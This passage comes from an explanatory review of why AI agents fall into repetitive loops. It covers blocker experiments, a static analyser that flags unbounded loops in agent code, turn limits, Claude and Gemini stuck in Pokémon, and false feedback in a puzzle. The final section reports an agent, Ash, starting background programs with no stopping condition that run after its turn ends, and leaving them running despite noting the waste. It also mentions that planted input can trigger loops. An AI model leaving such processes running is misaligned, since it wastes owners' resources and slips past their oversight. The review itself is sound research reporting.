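| Original with blocker | 71.3% | 5.7% | 25.3% | 14.71 |
| Trained | 13.6% | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.67 |
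| Trained with blocker | 13.7% | 1.3% | 27.7% | 4.84 |

The blocker changes the environment but not the policy. The model still gave the old call a high probability even after the warning. It also had to generate each call before the blocker could reject it, so blocking didn't reduce the model's computation.

Reducing loops didn't always increase task completion. Chen and colleagues tested a version of Qwen3-8B with extra training pairs from other environments. In AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, this version had a lower loop rate than the original model (40.9% versus 73.7%) but also completed fewer tasks (5.8% versus 7.0%).

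### Finding loops before the agent runs

The CodeGym agent could take at most 30 turns, but some agent programs have no such limit. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched published code for loops that could keep calling a model or a tool without an effective limit.

One example comes from a project called Bisheng. Its program calls the model in a loop that ends only when the model stops requesting tools. Each web search adds the request and a tool message to the history, and the program sends the longer history back to the model.

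Their analyser reads the code without running it, in three stages:

- It lists the places where the program repeats something, calls a model or tool, adds to its stored text or sets a limit. It also models eight common agent frameworks, because a framework may connect two steps in a loop that is not visible in the developer's own code.
- It joins these places in a graph and looks for strongly connected components, the same groups of mutually reachable nodes that locate attractors in a Morse graph.
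- It discards groups that are harmless or have a limit covering the whole cycle. An exit that depends on the model's output does not count as a limit.

A language model then filters out doubtful cases. The first stages produced 340 candidates from 6,549 code repositories, and the filter left 74. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 68, in 47 projects.

That is only 0.7% of the repositories, but the true share is probably higher. Reviewing alerts from two other methods turned up seven loops that the analyser had missed. The filter's results also varied between runs, and two repetitions of the analysis found only 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed loops.

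The most common type, with 17 cases, was a program that retries after an error. In one project, the program requests a plan from a model and repeats the request whenever it can't read the answer. If the model were deterministic and its input stayed the same, one unreadable plan would make the program retry forever, much as a wrong label trapped the clothing classifier. Another 16 cases involved repeated tool calls, and 14 involved conversations between agents with no turn limit.

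A confirmed case shows that nothing in the code is certain to stop the loop, though actual runs may never have gotten stuck in it. Whether there is a trap depends on the policy, and this analysis examines only the program around the policy.

### What a turn limit can do

Most agent frameworks let developers limit the number of turns an agent takes. Hou and colleagues found that developers sometimes leave the limit out, disable it or put it in the wrong place. Suppose one agent writes a report in at most ten turns, and a second agent sends it back until it is good enough. The number of drafts is unlimited because the ten-turn limit applies to each draft separately.

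A limit on the number of calls bounds how many a looping agent can waste, but a high limit still allows a lot of waste. Suppose an agent gets stuck in 5% of tasks and otherwise finishes in ten calls. With a limit of 200 calls, stuck runs add an average of 10 calls per task across all tasks and the other runs add 9.5, so more than half of all calls are wasted. A limit of 30 reduces the waste to about 14%, but it also cuts off any task that needs more than 30 calls.

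The limit ends the run without changing the policy. If the same task comes up again and the agent is deterministic, it will get stuck in the same place.

Stopping a run as soon as it looks stuck has a similar drawback. When Chen and colleagues did this with the original Qwen3-8B, the average number of steps fell from 15.00 to 13.08, and the share of tasks solved fell from 25.1% to 21.7%. The drop in tasks solved could be due to chance, but it fits the possibility that some of the stopped runs would have recovered. Reminding the model that it seemed stuck didn't help either. It then averaged 14.85 steps and solved 23.7% of tasks.

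### Language models stuck in *Pokémon*

An agent playing *Pokémon* can stay in one place for a long time if nobody stops it. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini have both played the early games in public, using software that turns the model's text into button presses. Unlike the agents in *PokeRL*, which learned from rewards and from penalties for repetition, these models rely on written reasoning and notes.

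An early Claude run in Pokémon ended because the model didn't realise it had to talk to a character called Bill. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, based on an interview with Anthropic's David Hershey, describes the model as stuck in an endless loop of bad decisions.

A later version, Claude Opus 4.5, spent weeks in an office building in the game. According to *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*, an account by people who followed the runs, it needed a key card on the floor in an out-of-the-way part of the building. The model searched the floors repeatedly, and when it came across the card, it often mistook it for an unimportant character. It finally picked up the card on what looked like a random visit, after just over 50,000 steps, more than the 29,000 it had taken to get there.

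This was a slow run, not a trap, but nobody watching could have known that until the model picked up the card. The model could have taken the right action but misread what was in front of it, much like the driverless cars that stood at a green light because the network apparently classified it as red. Opus 4.5 then spent another 112,000 steps in a mansion where switches open and close barriers.

Its successor, Opus 4.6, reached the last cave in about 30,000 steps and then stayed there for months. It had to push boulders onto floor switches but usually didn't recognise the switches. Opus 4.7 recognised them and finished the game in May 2026.

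Opus 4.7 also seemed quicker to notice that an approach wasn't working. This helped within a puzzle, but one viewer noted that the model also abandoned puzzles it could have solved and lost time travelling between them. Earlier versions did worse when stuck in a cave. They would use an ability that took them straight outside, which reset the puzzles and forced them to start again, so they went from a small loop into a larger one.

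We can't tell from these runs how much each improvement helped. The developer changed the software between versions, adding tools for enlarging and saving parts of the screen. Opus 4.7 could also enter more button presses in one step. Early set-ups for both Claude and Gemini had a second copy of the model that criticised the player to get it out of common mistakes, as *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* describes. Claude's set-up no longer had this critic when Opus 4.7 finished the game.

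Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), describes a different source of repetition. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed *Pokémon Blue* using software written by an independent developer, Joel Zhang. When the agent's history grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, it tended to repeat past actions instead of making new plans. The report calls this evidence anecdotal.

This seems to contradict the CodeGym experiments, in which removing part of the history caused repeats. Both effects may be real, since the model can see from a record of the latest call that it already has the answer, but a very long history also gives it thousands of old actions to copy.

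### When false feedback helps

If an agent repeats itself because its input stays the same, changing the input might stop the repetition, even if the new information is false. Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, tested this with a mechanical puzzle called a lockbox. It has four movable parts that can block one another, and the agent has to work out what order to move them in.

In the physical version, OpenAI's o1 model chose the moves and a robot arm carried them out. The model solved eight of ten trials whether it received colour images or an exact description of every part. It needed 11 moves to reach that success rate with images and 15 with the exact description, even though it misread the result of a move about 22% of the time with images and 5% with the description.

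Zenkri and Brock then moved to a simulation with another model, GPT-4o. With a set probability, the simulation reported the opposite of what a move had done. They ran 30 trials of up to 20 moves at each probability. The model solved 23.3% of trials when all reports were accurate and about 66% when 40% were false. Its success rate fell when more than 40% were false.

They suggest that false reports break up loops. When a part won't move, the puzzle looks the same, so the model has no new information that would lead it to try something else. In line with this, about 80% of trials with accurate reports contained a loop, and the share was about a quarter lower when 40% of reports were false. Settings with more loops tended to have less success (correlation of −0.69).

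That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because the study counts any sequence of three or more actions that occurs twice in a trial as a loop. With only four parts to choose from, this often happens by chance. An agent that picked parts at random would produce a loop in roughly four in five trials of 20 moves, but in only about one in four trials that ended after ten. Successful trials end early, so they would contain fewer loops even if loops did no harm.

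The rise in success, from 7 in 30 trials to about 20, doesn't depend on this definition and is unlikely to be chance. It also fits the CodeGym result, where a higher temperature helped Qwen3-8B solve more tasks even though it looped more. In both cases the extra randomness may simply have made the agent try more options. Comparing GPT-4o with an agent that chooses parts at random would show how much of the gain comes from this. The study covers one puzzle layout and two older models, so newer models may not benefit.

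### Loops that outlast the agent's turn

Agents that can message each other or start programs can create loops that cannot be seen in any single model call. The nine-day conversation described in the previous section was the last of four attempts by Shapira and colleagues to make agents waste resources. It used fewer than 300 tokens an hour, so an alarm for sudden high spending would probably not have gone off.

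In one of the other three attempts, a researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep checking its files until nothing changed. Ash waited about three minutes, found no further changes and stopped. In another, Ash contacted a second agent, Flux, which mistook its own messages for those of another copy of itself. Flux began posting its source code to compare itself with the supposed copy, but cleared up the confusion after about six minutes.

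In the remaining attempt, the researcher asked Ash to write the time of its latest check into a file and also to monitor that file, so that every check would change the file being checked. Ash started two background programs, one to update the file and one to watch it, and reported that the setup was complete. Ash itself didn't get caught in a loop, but neither program had a stopping condition. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly warned of wasted resources but left both programs running.

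Text that an outsider plants in an agent's input can also trigger endless loops, according to earlier work that Shapira and colleagues cite.

A turn limit would not have stopped Ash's background programs, because the agent had already finished its turn. A detector that looks for repeated tool calls would also have missed them, because they were repeating outside the conversation. To catch or stop such loops, the owner has to monitor the programs running on the machine as well as the agent's messages, or set a time limit on every program an agent starts.
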